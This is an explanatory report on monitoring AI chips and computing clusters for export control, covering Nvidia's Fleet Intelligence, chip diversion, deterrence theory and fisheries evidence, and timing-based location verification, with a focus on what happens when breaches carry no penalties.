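# Monitoring AI chips and computing clusters without penalties: how it would work and whether it can be enforced

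## What chip and compute monitoring is, and what it means to lack penalties

Chip and compute monitoring means finding out where advanced AI chips are and who uses the large computing clusters built from them. Governments and chip makers each do some of this monitoring, but much of it is still only proposed. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia, the American market leader in AI chips, announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States (cloud companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying the identity and location of chips. TechRadar noted in *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* that Nvidia had disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties for noncompliance. TecnoAndroid pointed out in *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) that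 the company also gave no starting date and did not specify exactly how the location checks would work. Contracts may well contain terms that a press release leaves out. Even so, the tools for monitoring chips are developing faster than settled rules for what happens when someone violates the requirements or stops reporting.

### Chips, licences and diversion

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models in data centres. Most are GPUs (graphics processing units), which were first made for video games and suit AI because they do many simple calculations at once. Manufacturers often put eight in a server, and data centres stack the servers in racks. A computing cluster is many such chips networked to work on one task. The hardware is small for its price. The largest smuggling allegation listed in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) concerns roughly 80,000 chips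 in servers worth $2.5 billion, or about $31,000 a chip. At that price, an eight-chip server small enough to fit in a van costs about $250,000.

Governments want to know where AI chips are mainly because some of them ban exports to certain countries. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022 because it believes their computing power matters for military strength and for the lead in AI. Such a ban is hard to enforce if nobody can tell where the chips went. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 was equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a third of China's total. Its 90 per cent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, which suggests how little of this trade anyone can see.

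Inspectors want to know more than a chip's location. A chip can be at its declared location but used entirely by a customer who could not lawfully have bought it. Lawyers call this remote access, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) described as using the computing power of chips in another company's data center, typically by renting it. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) therefore separates three things that an inspector might want to verify: a chip's end location, the end user who acquires or accesses it, and the end use, meaning what that user does with it. Avellar adds that the same methods could one day help states check one another's compliance with an international agreement on AI.

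An export licence is a government's permission to send an item to a particular recipient. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, issues licences for goods with both civilian and military uses, including AI chips. According to the International Trade Administration, an exporter may need a licence because of what the item is, how it will be used or who will use it. A licence therefore rests partly on a promise that the buyer will keep the chips in the agreed place and for the agreed purpose, which may stop being true after shipment.

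Diversion means moving a legally sold chip to a place or user that the export rules forbid. BIS (2012) defines it slightly more narrowly, as an item "intended for an authorized end-use and end-user" going to an unauthorised one instead, and warns that it is most common through large transshipment ports, where intermediaries handle much of the traffic. AI chips have usually been diverted in the way described by Erich Grunewald, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or some other third country imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them on to China. The shell company then disappears. Because the first sale is lawful and every document about it may be genuine, checks at the moment of export catch very little of this diversion, so interest has shifted to checks after export.

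### From a duty to a consequence

A monitoring system that penalizes breaches needs five things in sequence: a duty to report, a reading, a judgement that the reading shows a breach, an identified responsible party, and a consequence for that party. Each can fail. For example, suppose a neocloud outside Kuala Lumpur holds a few thousand licensed servers. In March someone loads server 212 into a van, and by May it is running in Shenzhen.

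If a neocloud has no duty to report its chips, no list will show when one goes missing. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software began without such a duty. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged it unlikely to control smuggling because operators could decline to take part. Some legal duties to report do exist. Katten explained in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that under a US rule of November 2026, shipments to five countries including Malaysia need a licence, while recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report monthly.

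Even if the neocloud has a duty, there may be no location reading to check. A server in a crate has no power and can't answer signals, and Avellar concedes that methods based on timing a chip's replies offer little visibility while hardware is in shipping or storage. Inspectors could ask for a video tour instead, but the neocloud could stage one or film a different server with a new label on it. A good reading may also never be passed on. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Fleet Intelligence does not by default oblige customers to share locations with Nvidia or the US government.

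Suppose a monitoring system shows that server 212 last replied on 14 March. Somebody has to decide what the silence means. The server may be at a repair shop, in pieces, or behind a badly configured firewall, and among several thousand machines a few will be unreachable on any given day for ordinary reasons. Avellar defines verification as obtaining information that determines "with a high degree of confidence" whether a violation has occurred, and silence alone falls well short of that. Interpreting silence seems to get less attention than it deserves. If a rule forbids moving a server to China but sets no limit on how long a server may stay silent, a smuggler can simply let the server go silent.

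If an official does conclude that the server has gone, it may still be unclear who is responsible. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* reports that Huang told senators Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, who assemble them with other companies' components and sell the machines to data centres or cloud providers. In the invented case, the neocloud produces a receipt showing that it sold number 212 to a leasing firm in February, but the firm turns out to have been a rented mailbox. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argued that location checks would reveal which devices smugglers had taken and which exporters and downstream firms had been involved. That would give investigators a place to start, though a name on a sales record is not proof of who arranged the van.

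Finally, suppose the investigators find that a director of the neocloud, who still works in Kuala Lumpur, signed the false receipt. He may face no penalty, because the rule may provide no sanction, the agency may lack the staff to bring the case, or its authority may stop at a border. Avellar says explicitly that verification mechanisms detect violations but do not enforce compliance on their own. Authorities still have to investigate suspected violations and take enforcement action once they confirm them.

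Each link depends on the ones before it, so modest weaknesses compound. If each of the five links holds 80% of the time, given that the earlier ones held, only about a third of breaches lead to a consequence (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). If the last link never holds, no breach leads to a consequence, however good the sensors are. The sensors can still be useful, because a government that learns where its chips go can change its licensing rules, refuse the next shipment or warn an exporter without punishing anyone.

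### Four ways to lack penalties

"No penalties" can describe quite different situations, and the remedy for one does nothing for another.

1. There may be no legal duty. The industry best practices against diversion that BIS published in 2011 urge exporters to investigate their foreign customers, and state that they create "no legal obligation to comply".
2. There may be a duty with no sanction attached. Nvidia's requirement for foreign neoclouds is the nearest chip example, although it is a supplier's demand and not a statute, and the company may have sanctions that it hasn't announced.
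3. There may be a sanction on paper that the authorities rarely apply. US law punishes chip smuggling, but Transformer reported that BIS had such limited resources that cracking down on it had proved almost impossible.
4. There may be a sanction that cannot reach the offender. A dealer in Shenzhen who resells restricted Nvidia chips commits no offence under local law, since, as Epoch AI notes, selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China.

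Even the voluntary best practices can still matter to a company, because BIS says it may consider compliance with them when it assesses that company's conduct. Enforcement is rare, but US prosecutors have charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro over the $2.5 billion case mentioned above. Avellar still described BIS in July 2026 as struggling with a small budget and outdated technology, and thought that even the $450 million the administration had requested for the next fiscal year would not fully meet its needs.

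Some remedies are harder than others. A legislature can create a duty or add a fine by passing a law. Enforcing sanctions that have gone unused takes money, staff and some political will. Punishing an offender beyond the law's reach requires the cooperation of another government, in this case the one whose companies want the chips.

### Penalties and other consequences

A penalty is a punishment that the law imposes for a breach, such as a fine, prison, seizure of goods or loss of a licence. A consequence is any harm to the violator that follows a breach, whoever imposes it, including lost supply, lost reputation and hardware that stops working. All penalties are consequences, but much of what currently happens to companies suspected of diverting chips is not a penalty.

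A supplier can stop selling to a customer without a court ruling. Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, on a no-sale list after Nvidia met obstruction when it tried to inspect some shipments, according to testimony by Jensen Huang on 3 December 2026 reported in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Huang also said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. For a business that depends on renting out Nvidia chips, losing access to them could easily do more harm than a fine.

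Nvidia had taken a milder approach earlier in November, when it made enrolment in Fleet Intelligence a condition of official partner status for cloud companies in Southeast Asia. Infobae reported that partners get preferential access to chips. The law can also put pressure on data centres through their suppliers, without punishing the data centres for staying silent. Katten explained that under the November rule, a supplier counts as knowing of a prohibited end use if a data-centre customer refuses to provide information about the data centre's own customers. The supplier bears the legal risk, so a data centre that refuses to answer may be unable to find anyone who will ship to it.

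Monitoring at present mostly does not involve disabling hardware, the consequence people most often imagine. Jacobs reported that Fleet Intelligence cannot switch off a GPU. The Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require companies to verify that exported chips remain where they are authorised to be, would not change this. In *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page supporting the bill, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes a clause of the bill that bars reading it as requiring a kill switch. The bill was not yet law in early December 2026, but Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill.

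The distinction matters when interpreting evidence. If companies report faithfully under a scheme with no fines, they may be responding to the monitoring itself, or they may fear losing their next chip delivery. Private consequences are also less dependable than fines because a supplier that cuts off a customer loses the sale. Nvidia may accept that loss while a Senate committee is watching and be less willing to when there is less scrutiny.

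### The kinds of evidence

Nobody has run a large chip-monitoring scheme for long enough to measure its effect with and without penalties, so the evidence has to come from several kinds of source. Deterrence theory sets out the assumptions under which the prospect of discovery alone should change behaviour, but it can't establish whether they hold for a smuggler in Johor. Engineering analysis can show the limits of what a reading proves about a chip's position, but not what an official will do with the reading. Legal texts establish who owes which duty and how severe the sanction could be, though they are a poor guide to how often anyone applies it.

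Smuggling cases come closest to the subject and show the five links failing in practice, but they include only the smuggling that was caught. Epoch AI had to guess what share of diversion is detected. Its median guess was 25 per cent, with a range of 10 to 80, based partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Evidence from data centre reporting duties has a different bias, since it shows how ordinary, mostly law-abiding operators behave when little happens to those who file late or not at all.

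Data covering many years has to come from outside the chip industry. Fishing offers about the closest comparison to a chip that stops replying, because boats carry transmitters that captains can switch off, and governments differ greatly in how strictly they enforce the rules. However, a fishing boat eventually has to return to port, while a stolen server doesn't. Field experiments that randomly assign monitoring or the threat of a penalty can separate the effects of the two, but usually in settings where much less money is at stake. Under some treaties, inspectors monitor states that no court can fine, but most of those states agreed to be inspected, unlike smugglers.

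## What theory says about detection without punishment

Most economic work on law-breaking starts from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which assumes that a person commits an offence if he expects more from it than from anything else he could do with his time and money. On this view, smugglers differ from other people in the benefits and costs they face, not in their psychology.

### The deterrence formula

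Becker worked with a single probability, the chance of conviction. For monitoring it helps to split that chance in two, because a location check can reveal a missing server without making anyone act on it. Let G be the offender's gain, p the chance of detection, q the chance that detection leads to a sanction, and F what the sanction costs him. (A prison term enters F as a sum of money that he would find equally unpleasant to lose.) An offender who goes ahead collects G and loses F with probability p × q, so he expects to end up with G − p × q × F. If he cares only about money, he holds back when

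G < p × q × F.

Several steps make up q. For *Blue Water Crime* (1998), Kuperan and Sutinen interviewed 318 Malaysian trawler fishermen about fishing in a closed zone. They asked separately about the chance of detection, which is p, and the chances of arrest after detection, of a court case after arrest, and of a guilty verdict.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a smuggler makes $100,000 on each server he diverts, that the sanction (F) costs him $1 million a server, and that half of all detections lead to a sanction (q = 0.5). Each detection then costs him $500,000 on average, so he stops once the chance of detection (p) exceeds 20%. Epoch AI's median guess of a 25% detection rate would be just enough. If only one detection in five leads to a sanction, the threshold rises to 50%, and at one in ten it reaches 100%. Below one in ten, even perfect detection is not enough. If no detection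 leads to a sanction (q = 0), his expected penalty is zero whatever p is, and adding sensors does not deter him.

The benefit of better sensors is also limited, because p can't exceed 100%. If inspectors already detect 60% of diversion, perfect sensors would raise the expected penalty by two-thirds. Raising q from 5% to 50% would multiply it by ten.

Becker noted a common view among people with judicial experience that the chance of punishment deters more than its size. This does not make a case for monitoring alone, because the view is about the chance of conviction, which detection raises only if someone follows up. In Becker's model, the view also holds only for offenders who like risk. A smuggler who dislikes risk would stop somewhat below the 20% threshold in the example, while one who enjoys risk would continue above it.

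F can also be the value of lost supply. Suppose there is no fine, but one detection in five leads a supplier to cut off a cloud company whose future business is worth $2 million. Then q × F is $400,000 and the threshold is 25%, close to the original figure. But a shell company set up to handle one shipment loses almost nothing if a supplier refuses to deal with it again.

In *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, a survey of the theory, Heyes (2000) explained that once a firm has decided to break a rule, how far it goes depends on how the penalty increases with the seriousness of the offence. If the hypothetical $1 million fine were the same for every shipment, whatever its size, a smuggler moving ten servers would gain $1 million and expect to lose at most $500,000, so he would go ahead even if detection were certain.

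### Why firms may comply when fines are small and rare

This formula predicts that many firms will break rules that they in fact obey. *Regulatory dealing*, an economics paper on the puzzle, reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursues the violations it observes and that the fines are small compared with the cost of complying, yet firms comply a significant part of the time. Regulators cannot simply raise the fines. Heyes quotes the economist Winston Harrington, who observed that many states cap them by law and that severe but rarely used penalties "might seem capricious and unfair".

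Harrington's 1988 explanation was that firms look ahead to the next inspection. In his model, the regulator sorts firms into two groups. It inspects the first group rarely and fines violators little. If it catches a firm in that group violating the rules, it moves the firm to the second group, where inspections are frequent and fines are higher. A firm in the second group that passes an inspection has some chance of returning to the first.

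In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) put numbers to this model and tested it on 114 students. In one version, complying cost 200 experimental dollars a round. The closely watched group faced a 50% chance of inspection and a fine of 300, so the expected fine was only 150, and a firm that considered only the current round would cheat. But a firm that passed an inspection had a 90% chance of returning to the easy group, where the expected fine was 10, and the game had a 90% chance of continuing after each round. A firm in the watched group therefore expects total costs of about 877 if it complies whenever it is in that group and cheats whenever it is in the easy group, compared with 1,500 if it never complies.

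Firms in the watched group must have a realistic chance of leaving it. If passing an inspection brings only a 10% chance of release, the total cost of complying in the watched group rises to about 1,737, and never complying becomes cheaper. A regulator that almost never took neoclouds off its watch list would lose most of its leverage.

The students behaved roughly as the model predicts, but the difference between the groups was much smaller. In the version with the 90% chance of release, students in the watched group complied 63% of the time, against 11% in the other group, where the theory implied 100% and zero. Raymond (1999) argued in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* that the result need not hold when firms differ and the regulator doesn't know their costs, as is surely the case for an agency watching foreign data centres. *Regulatory dealing* offers a rival explanation,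 in which the agency tolerates some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere. For instance, an export agency might overlook late reports from a neocloud that lets its inspectors in.

These results depend on penalties, so they do not show that monitoring alone would produce compliance. In Harrington's model, firms want to avoid the second group because the fine there is larger. If both fines in Cason and Gangadharan's version are set to zero, a firm for which compliance has any cost spends least by never complying. More frequent checks might still deter violations slightly if the checks themselves are a nuisance, for example because staff have to open racks and read out serial numbers, but that burden is itself a small penalty.

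### Offenders who cannot pay

A large fine (F) may deter little if the offender cannot pay it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed people and firms that are "judgment proof", meaning that they own less than a court could order them to pay. A party with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because it can lose no more than that. Shavell was writing about accidents, but the same reasoning applies to smuggling, so a fine counts in the deterrence formula only up to the value of the offender's assets. If the shell company in the invented example owns $50,000 and is certain to be caught and fined, it loses $50,000 against a gain of $100,000, whether the fine is $1 million or $2 million.

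Companies can arrange to be in this position. Heyes describes research by Ringleb and Wiggins on large American corporations that put their riskiest activities into subsidiaries with few assets, so that claims could not reach the parent. Diverting chips through a shell company works the same way, except that the shell exists only to commit the breach.

Shavell considered several remedies, and some suit chips better than others. Compulsory liability insurance works when the insurer can observe how careful its customer is, but no sensible insurer would cover deliberate smuggling, and Shavell noted that courts may void contracts that do. A minimum asset requirement would keep out shell companies with few assets, but Shavell (2005) pointed out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that it would also keep out some small firms that would have done no harm. Extending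 liability to a parent company or other related party helps if that party has assets and some control over what the offender does. Prison can deter a person who has no money, but only where a court can reach them.

Shavell found a more hopeful result for careless companies. Firms have a stronger incentive to take care under a rule that excuses those that took proper care than under one that makes them pay for any harm they cause. This is because proper care removes their liability entirely under the first rule, but only makes it less likely under the second. Even a firm with fewer assets than the harm it could cause may then find care worthwhile. A thinly funded neocloud, for example, might do its checks properly if doing so protected it from blame when a customer diverted a server. A smuggler would gain nothing from this protection because his business depends on diverting servers.

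### When enforcement raises the gain

Fisheries economists took up Becker's model early. According to Kuperan and Sutinen, Sutinen and Andersen combined it with a model of fish stocks in 1985 to study how much enforcement a government should buy. Patrols cost money, so a regulator who takes that into account will normally not try to catch everyone. The combined model also lets the gain from illegal fishing vary, whereas the simple formula treats it as fixed.

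Kuperan and Sutinen found a version of this problem in Malaysia. If patrols keep most trawlers out of the coastal zone, fish there become more plentiful, and the next trawler to sneak in earns more. Chip controls plausibly have a similar effect, because controls that work make chips scarcer in China and so raise the smuggler's margin. If the hypothetical margin doubled to $200,000 a server, the threshold for p would double from 20% to 40%, and detection rates between those two figures would no longer be enough.

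Offenders can also spend part of the gain on lowering p. Heyes modelled firms that invest in being hard to inspect, for example by building clean dummy areas for the inspector. In his model, more frequent inspections encourage this spending and more thorough ones discourage it. For chips, asking a server for its location every minute instead of every day adds frequency. Checking that the reply comes from the licensed server and not a stand-in adds thoroughness. By Heyes's argument, the check is probably the better use of money.

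### Legitimacy, norms and escalating sanctions

The opposing account starts with people who comply even when breaking the rules would earn them more. Kuperan and Sutinen cite studies in which 50% to 90% of fishermen normally obeyed the rules, although the odds of getting caught were under 1%. Typical fines in the groundfish fishery of the north-eastern United States ran from $3,000 to $15,000, so the expected fine was below $150. Flagrant violators grossed about $15,000 a trip from breaking the rules. When asked why they complied, many fishermen talked about doing the right thing.

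The psychologist Tom Tyler argued that people obey authorities they regard as legitimate, and that fair procedures do more for legitimacy than favourable results. Kuperan and Sutinen's survey of fishermen gave this mixed support. Fishermen violated more if they believed that many others did, and less if they scored high on a test of moral reasoning. But their opinions of the authorities had no consistent effect, and whether the rule benefited everyone seemed to matter more than whether the procedure was fair. Voluntary compliance was also low, with about 75% of the sample admitting that they had fished in the closed zone. Fishermen who thought detection and conviction more likely fished illegally on fewer days, but they were no less likely to fish illegally at all. In Tanzania, by contrast, Eggert and Lokina's *Regulatory Compliance in Lake Victoria Fisheries* found that deterrence affected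 both whether fishermen broke the rules and how often.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because Becker's full model includes a catch-all term for other influences, such as a person's willingness to break the law. They differ over how much these influences affect compliance and whether a regulator can change them.

Rules on chips may have little legitimacy. *Toward a Theory of Compliance in State-Regulated Livelihoods* (2011) argues that laws on how people earn a living tend to provoke resistance because they restrict conduct that most people consider morally acceptable. Selling a used server is ordinary commerce. A Malaysian neocloud subject to an American export rule also had no part in electing the government that wrote it. In Kuperan and Sutinen's data, fishermen who thought the authorities had considered their views spent fewer days in the closed zone, so consulting foreign companies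 might help a little.

Kuperan and Sutinen still thought regulators needed enforcement. They thought most groups contain a small core of chronic violators who respond only to potential gains and penalties. In two New England shellfisheries, this core was roughly 10% of the group. If these people break the rules openly and nothing happens, the others conclude that the system is unfair and doesn't work. Some of them stop complying, which gives the rest another reason to stop. Good monitoring could speed this up, since it may show every compliant company who is breaking the rules without being punished.

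Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) proposes that regulators begin with persuasion and move up a pyramid of responses only when it fails, from a warning letter to a civil fine, then prosecution, and finally the loss of a licence. Most cases should end near the bottom, partly because both sides know that the regulator can escalate. A friendly phone call from an agency that can revoke a licence carries more weight than the same call from one that can't. Monitoring suits the bottom of the pyramid because it lets officials call early, but without the upper levels they have no stronger response if the call fails.

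### An honest company, a careless one and a smuggler

Suppose monitoring works well but a breach has no consequences of any kind. An honest cloud company wants to obey and will pay something to do so. A careless one doesn't want to divert chips but skips checks that take time or money. A smuggler diverts chips for a living.

| Account | Honest company | Careless company | Smuggler |
|---|---|---|---|
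| Deterrence (Becker) | Complies as it would have anyway | Skips any check that costs more than it saves | Carries on |
| Closer inspection later (Harrington) | Complies | Ignores the inspections once it learns that nothing follows | Carries on, or drops the company before the next visit |
| Limited assets (Shavell) | Complies | Has no liability to avoid, however much it owns | Carries on, and a new fine would not reach his shell companies |
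| Gains that rise with scarcity (Sutinen and Andersen) | Complies, under growing temptation | Asks fewer questions as buyers offer more | Earns more on each server |
| Legitimacy (Kuperan and Sutinen; Tyler) | Complies at first, but may stop as others go unpunished | Copies its competitors | Carries on |
| Escalating sanctions (Ayres and Braithwaite) | Fixes mistakes after a call | Fixes them a few times, then stops answering | Carries on |

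All six accounts make the same prediction about smugglers, but their predictions differ for careless companies and for how long honest companies stay honest. Evidence should be most useful in those two cases.

In practice, however, a monitor cannot tell in advance which companies are smugglers. A server that stops reporting may just be unplugged, so a smuggler's best cover is to seem careless, as long as carelessness has no consequences. Even a mild consequence for prolonged silence, such as a compulsory visit before the next delivery, would make that cover less attractive.

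### What monitoring can do without deterring

Monitoring can correct honest errors even if it deters nobody. A company may move servers to a new building and forget to update its licence, or send a faulty server for repair in a country where it isn't allowed. An automatic query the next morning could resolve either case. The absence of penalties may even help, because fear of a fine gives a company a reason to hide its mistakes. Heyes's survey gives the counterargument. Regulators save on detection when they ask firms to report their own violations, but in models of self-reporting, firms report to avoid the risk of something worse. A company that faces no consequences for concealing a breach has little reason to report it, unless it is already honest.

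Monitoring can also help inspectors choose which sites to visit. If ten of 1,000 data centres diverted chips and the budget covered 50 visits a year, random visits would find an average of one diverter every two years. If monitoring flagged 100 sites, including eight of the ten, 50 random visits to flagged sites would find an average of four a year. The other 46 visits would go to innocent companies, which is tolerable if a flag leads to a visit but much less so if it leads to a fine.

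Location records can also serve as evidence, in which case monitoring raises q as well as p. If the records are kept, they stay useful for a while, because a government that lacks the authority or staff to bring a case this year may have both later.

Of all the uses of monitoring data, informing policy depends least on enforcement. Heyes warns that official compliance figures usually count a firm as compliant until someone shows otherwise. In 1979 the US General Accounting Office estimated that only 3% of the sites classed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were. An early White House study of such sites found that 65% broke the limits, but only 11% of the time, with excess emissions of around 10% of the standard. Many small lapses call for a different policy from a few enormous ones, and a government can't tell which problem it has without measurement. The EPA acknowledged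 in *Environmental Compliance and Enforcement* (1987) that there was still little empirical data on how to achieve broad compliance with environmental law. Chip controls are much younger, and a few years of accurate location data might be worth having even without fines for smugglers.

### Predictions that evidence can test

1. Better detection should reduce deliberate breaches where sanctions are likely and do little where they are not. If it reduces them equally in both places, the deterrence formula is wrong or some hidden consequence is at work.
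2. Where silence costs nothing, offenders should switch off their trackers instead of changing what they do, and the gaps should cluster where the illegal gain is largest.
3. Monitoring without sanctions should reduce late, missing and mistaken reports more than it reduces deliberate diversion.
4. Firms that an inspector has recently caught should comply better than others, but only if a real sanction awaits those caught again.
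5. Diversion should concentrate in new companies with few assets, and higher fines alone should not drive it out of them.
6. If legitimacy matters, compliance should start higher than the expected penalties can explain and then decline as offenders visibly go unpunished. A trial lasting a few months would miss that decline and make monitoring without penalties look better than it is.

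## How a chip's location is checked, and what a failed check can trigger

For AI chips, the chance of detection in the deterrence formula depends on what a location check can establish. Most current proposals for these checks rely on timing. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a message quickly must be close to the computer that sent it. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compared several ways of locating chips and found timing the most promising, mainly because a timed reply is harder to fake than a satellite position.

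### A timed check, step by step

An unsigned outline, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, draws on interviews with seven professors and describes how the check could work. The operator first rents landmark servers in ordinary data centres. These are trusted computers at known locations. Suppose one landmark is in Singapore, and a cloud company across town says it holds a particular chip.

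1. The chip connects to the landmark over an encrypted link.
2. The landmark sends a challenge, such as a random number that nobody could have predicted, and notes the time.
3. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key that the manufacturer stored in it, and sends the signed reply back.
4. The landmark notes when the reply arrives and checks the signature. It repeats the measurement, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest delay, which is the one that congestion has affected least.
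5. The landmark converts that delay into a maximum distance. Other landmarks do the same, and the chip should lie where all their circles overlap.

The signed reply is a form of attestation, in which a chip proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it. Without a signature, any computer in Singapore could answer for a chip that had left the country. Most GPUs cannot run the whole exchange, so the server's general-purpose processor (CPU) has to handle it for them. The CPU should only pass on messages that the GPU has signed. If the CPU could copy the key, the landmark might measure the distance to the wrong machine.

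The maximum distance comes from a short formula:

d ≤ v × t / 2

Here d is the distance from the landmark to the chip, v is the signal's speed and t is the round-trip time. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies after 4 milliseconds can be at most 400 km away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 km from Singapore, would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer the Singapore landmark by fibre, and about 25 milliseconds even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. A reply in 4 milliseconds therefore rules out Shanghai, if the key is still inside the chip.

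The landmark can only measure travel time and signing time together, so each extra millisecond the chip spends signing adds 100 km to its maximum possible distance from the landmark. The chip therefore has to sign quickly.

### Slow replies, borders and silence

The formula gives only an upper limit on the chip's distance. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip is within 4,000 km of Singapore, so it could be in Shanghai or in Singapore itself. Data rarely takes the shortest path across the internet, which raises this limit. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that passes through Stockholm, Munich and then Stockholm again, covering 11,050 km when the direct distance is about 7,500 km. If a landmark in New York timed a chip in Moscow over this route, the measurement would not rule out parts of northern China.

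*Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016), a paper on checking where websites' servers are, reported that delay still correlates strongly with distance despite winding routes and congestion. But that correlation is across many machines, so one slow reply doesn't prove that a chip has moved. It means only that the owner has failed to prove the chip is nearby.

Honest owners therefore need to be able to pass. If the operator sets v to the speed of light in fibre, a holder with an unusually fast link could appear closer than they are. Setting v to the speed of light in a vacuum prevents this, but many lawful chips will then answer too slowly to pass. After some experiments with real delay data, IAPS thought that this might happen in more than half of cases.

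The problem is worse near borders. IAPS puts Seoul about 600 km from Qingdao, on the Chinese coast. Under the vacuum limit, a landmark in Seoul must get a chip's reply within 4 milliseconds to rule out Qingdao. A reply from a chip in Busan, some 320 km from Seoul, would take 3.2 milliseconds over perfectly straight fibre. If the route were half as long again, it would take 4.8 milliseconds, and the chip would fail the check even though it had not moved. A second landmark, in Busan, would fix this.

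*AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, a post on the LessWrong forum, shows how close a landmark may need to be. In its example, a chip must reply within 6 milliseconds, and real traffic takes 0.03 milliseconds per kilometre, six times as long as light in fibre. For the chip to pass, the landmark must therefore be within 100 km. But passing proves only that the chip is within 900 km, because light in a vacuum could travel that far and back in 6 milliseconds. The author worried that putting trusted servers this close to every sensitive chip might be prohibitive.

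A chip's failure to reply is even harder to interpret, because firewalls in a well-run data centre normally block unexpected messages from outside. The owner has to open a path for the landmarks before any check can succeed. In one version that Avellar describes, the holder starts the exchange at the request of BIS.

As a partial remedy, the unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests requiring owners to report events such as resale or decommissioning. If an owner has already reported that a server is going for repair, nobody needs to ask why it stops responding. This works only if owners have some reason to file the reports.

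### How accurate timed checks are

IAPS estimates that timing methods are accurate to between 10 and 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and the number of landmarks. It cites work with a median error below 10 km where landmarks were plentiful and well placed. The unsigned outline cites two other tests that located machines to within about 100 km, one by Kohls and Diaz using 80 landmarks in Europe and one by Sheng and colleagues using 450 in the United States. An error of that size is small enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but too large to distinguish one suburb of Johor from another.

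These tests used ordinary networked computers, and the results may not carry over to AI chips, which sit behind firewalls and depend on a CPU to relay their replies. Avellar reports that someone has built a rudimentary prototype for Nvidia's H100 chip, but gives no error figure for it. A median also doesn't show how large the errors are in the worst half of the results, and those errors are the ones that lead to false accusations.

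Calibration introduces its own errors. In the outline's preferred method, landmarks measure the delays between one another to estimate how delay relates to distance in their region. A curve that about 95% of these measurements fall below then sets the maximum distance. This gives smaller circles than the physical limit does, but about one measurement in 20 lies outside its own circle. If five landmarks each had an independent 5% chance of such an error, at least one would exclude the chip's true position 23% of the time. The system therefore has to tolerate a few landmarks that disagree with the rest, which it also needs to do in case someone has tampered with one.

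These checks depend on the key identifying the chip. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warned that someone with physical access might be able to extract the key. They proposed identifying each GPU by measurable quirks of its hardware instead, and re-identified up to 100% of GPUs in small-scale tests. That result may not hold for tens of thousands of nearly identical chips, or as those chips age.

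Even so, a check that a well-funded state could defeat may still catch a trading company. IAPS expected timed checks to deter most potential cheats. It thought adding a central registry of chips and their declared locations would make large-scale deception impractical for most groups other than states.

### What Fleet Intelligence collects and who receives it

Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia is making compulsory for foreign neoclouds, began as a tool for running data centres, and location is a small part of its documented design. The customer installs a program called an agent on each server that holds GPUs. According to Nvidia's source code page, the agent records each GPU's power use, temperature, clock speed, memory use and errors, along with the server's processor, disk and network activity. It sends these readings to a cloud service that Nvidia manages, and the customer views them on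 a dashboard. Nvidia's technical introduction says that the agent cannot change anything on the server, and that the company publishes the source code so customers can see what the agent sends.

The software also checks each GPU's integrity, daily or on demand. The GPU signs measurements of its own state, and a separate Nvidia service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. This attestation confirms that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. It does not show the chip's location, so a genuine chip would pass in Shenzhen as easily as in Kuala Lumpur. The check also works only on Nvidia's two most recent generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Owners of the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, can run the software but get no attestation.

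On location, the technical introduction mentions only "compute zones", groups of servers enrolled at the same physical site or in the same cloud. Nvidia's release notes for a test version describe setting the zone on the agent, so it may just be a label that the customer enters. Nvidia has also worked on using timing to locate chips. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) cites a Reuters report from December 2025 that communication times with Nvidia's servers could show which country a chip was in. Nvidia has not specified how the location checks for audits will work, so it is unclear whether neoclouds will face a timed check or fill in a form.

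Accounts also differ on who sees the data. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* quotes the technology site TechCrunch as reporting that the software does not provide data directly to Nvidia and "cannot unilaterally identify smuggled inventory". But Nvidia owns the cloud service that receives the readings, and Jacobs inferred from this that the company could see chips turning up where they shouldn't be. Perhaps Nvidia stores the data on the customer's behalf without the right to search it for smuggled chips. That would fit Infobae's report that customers need not share locations with Nvidia by default.

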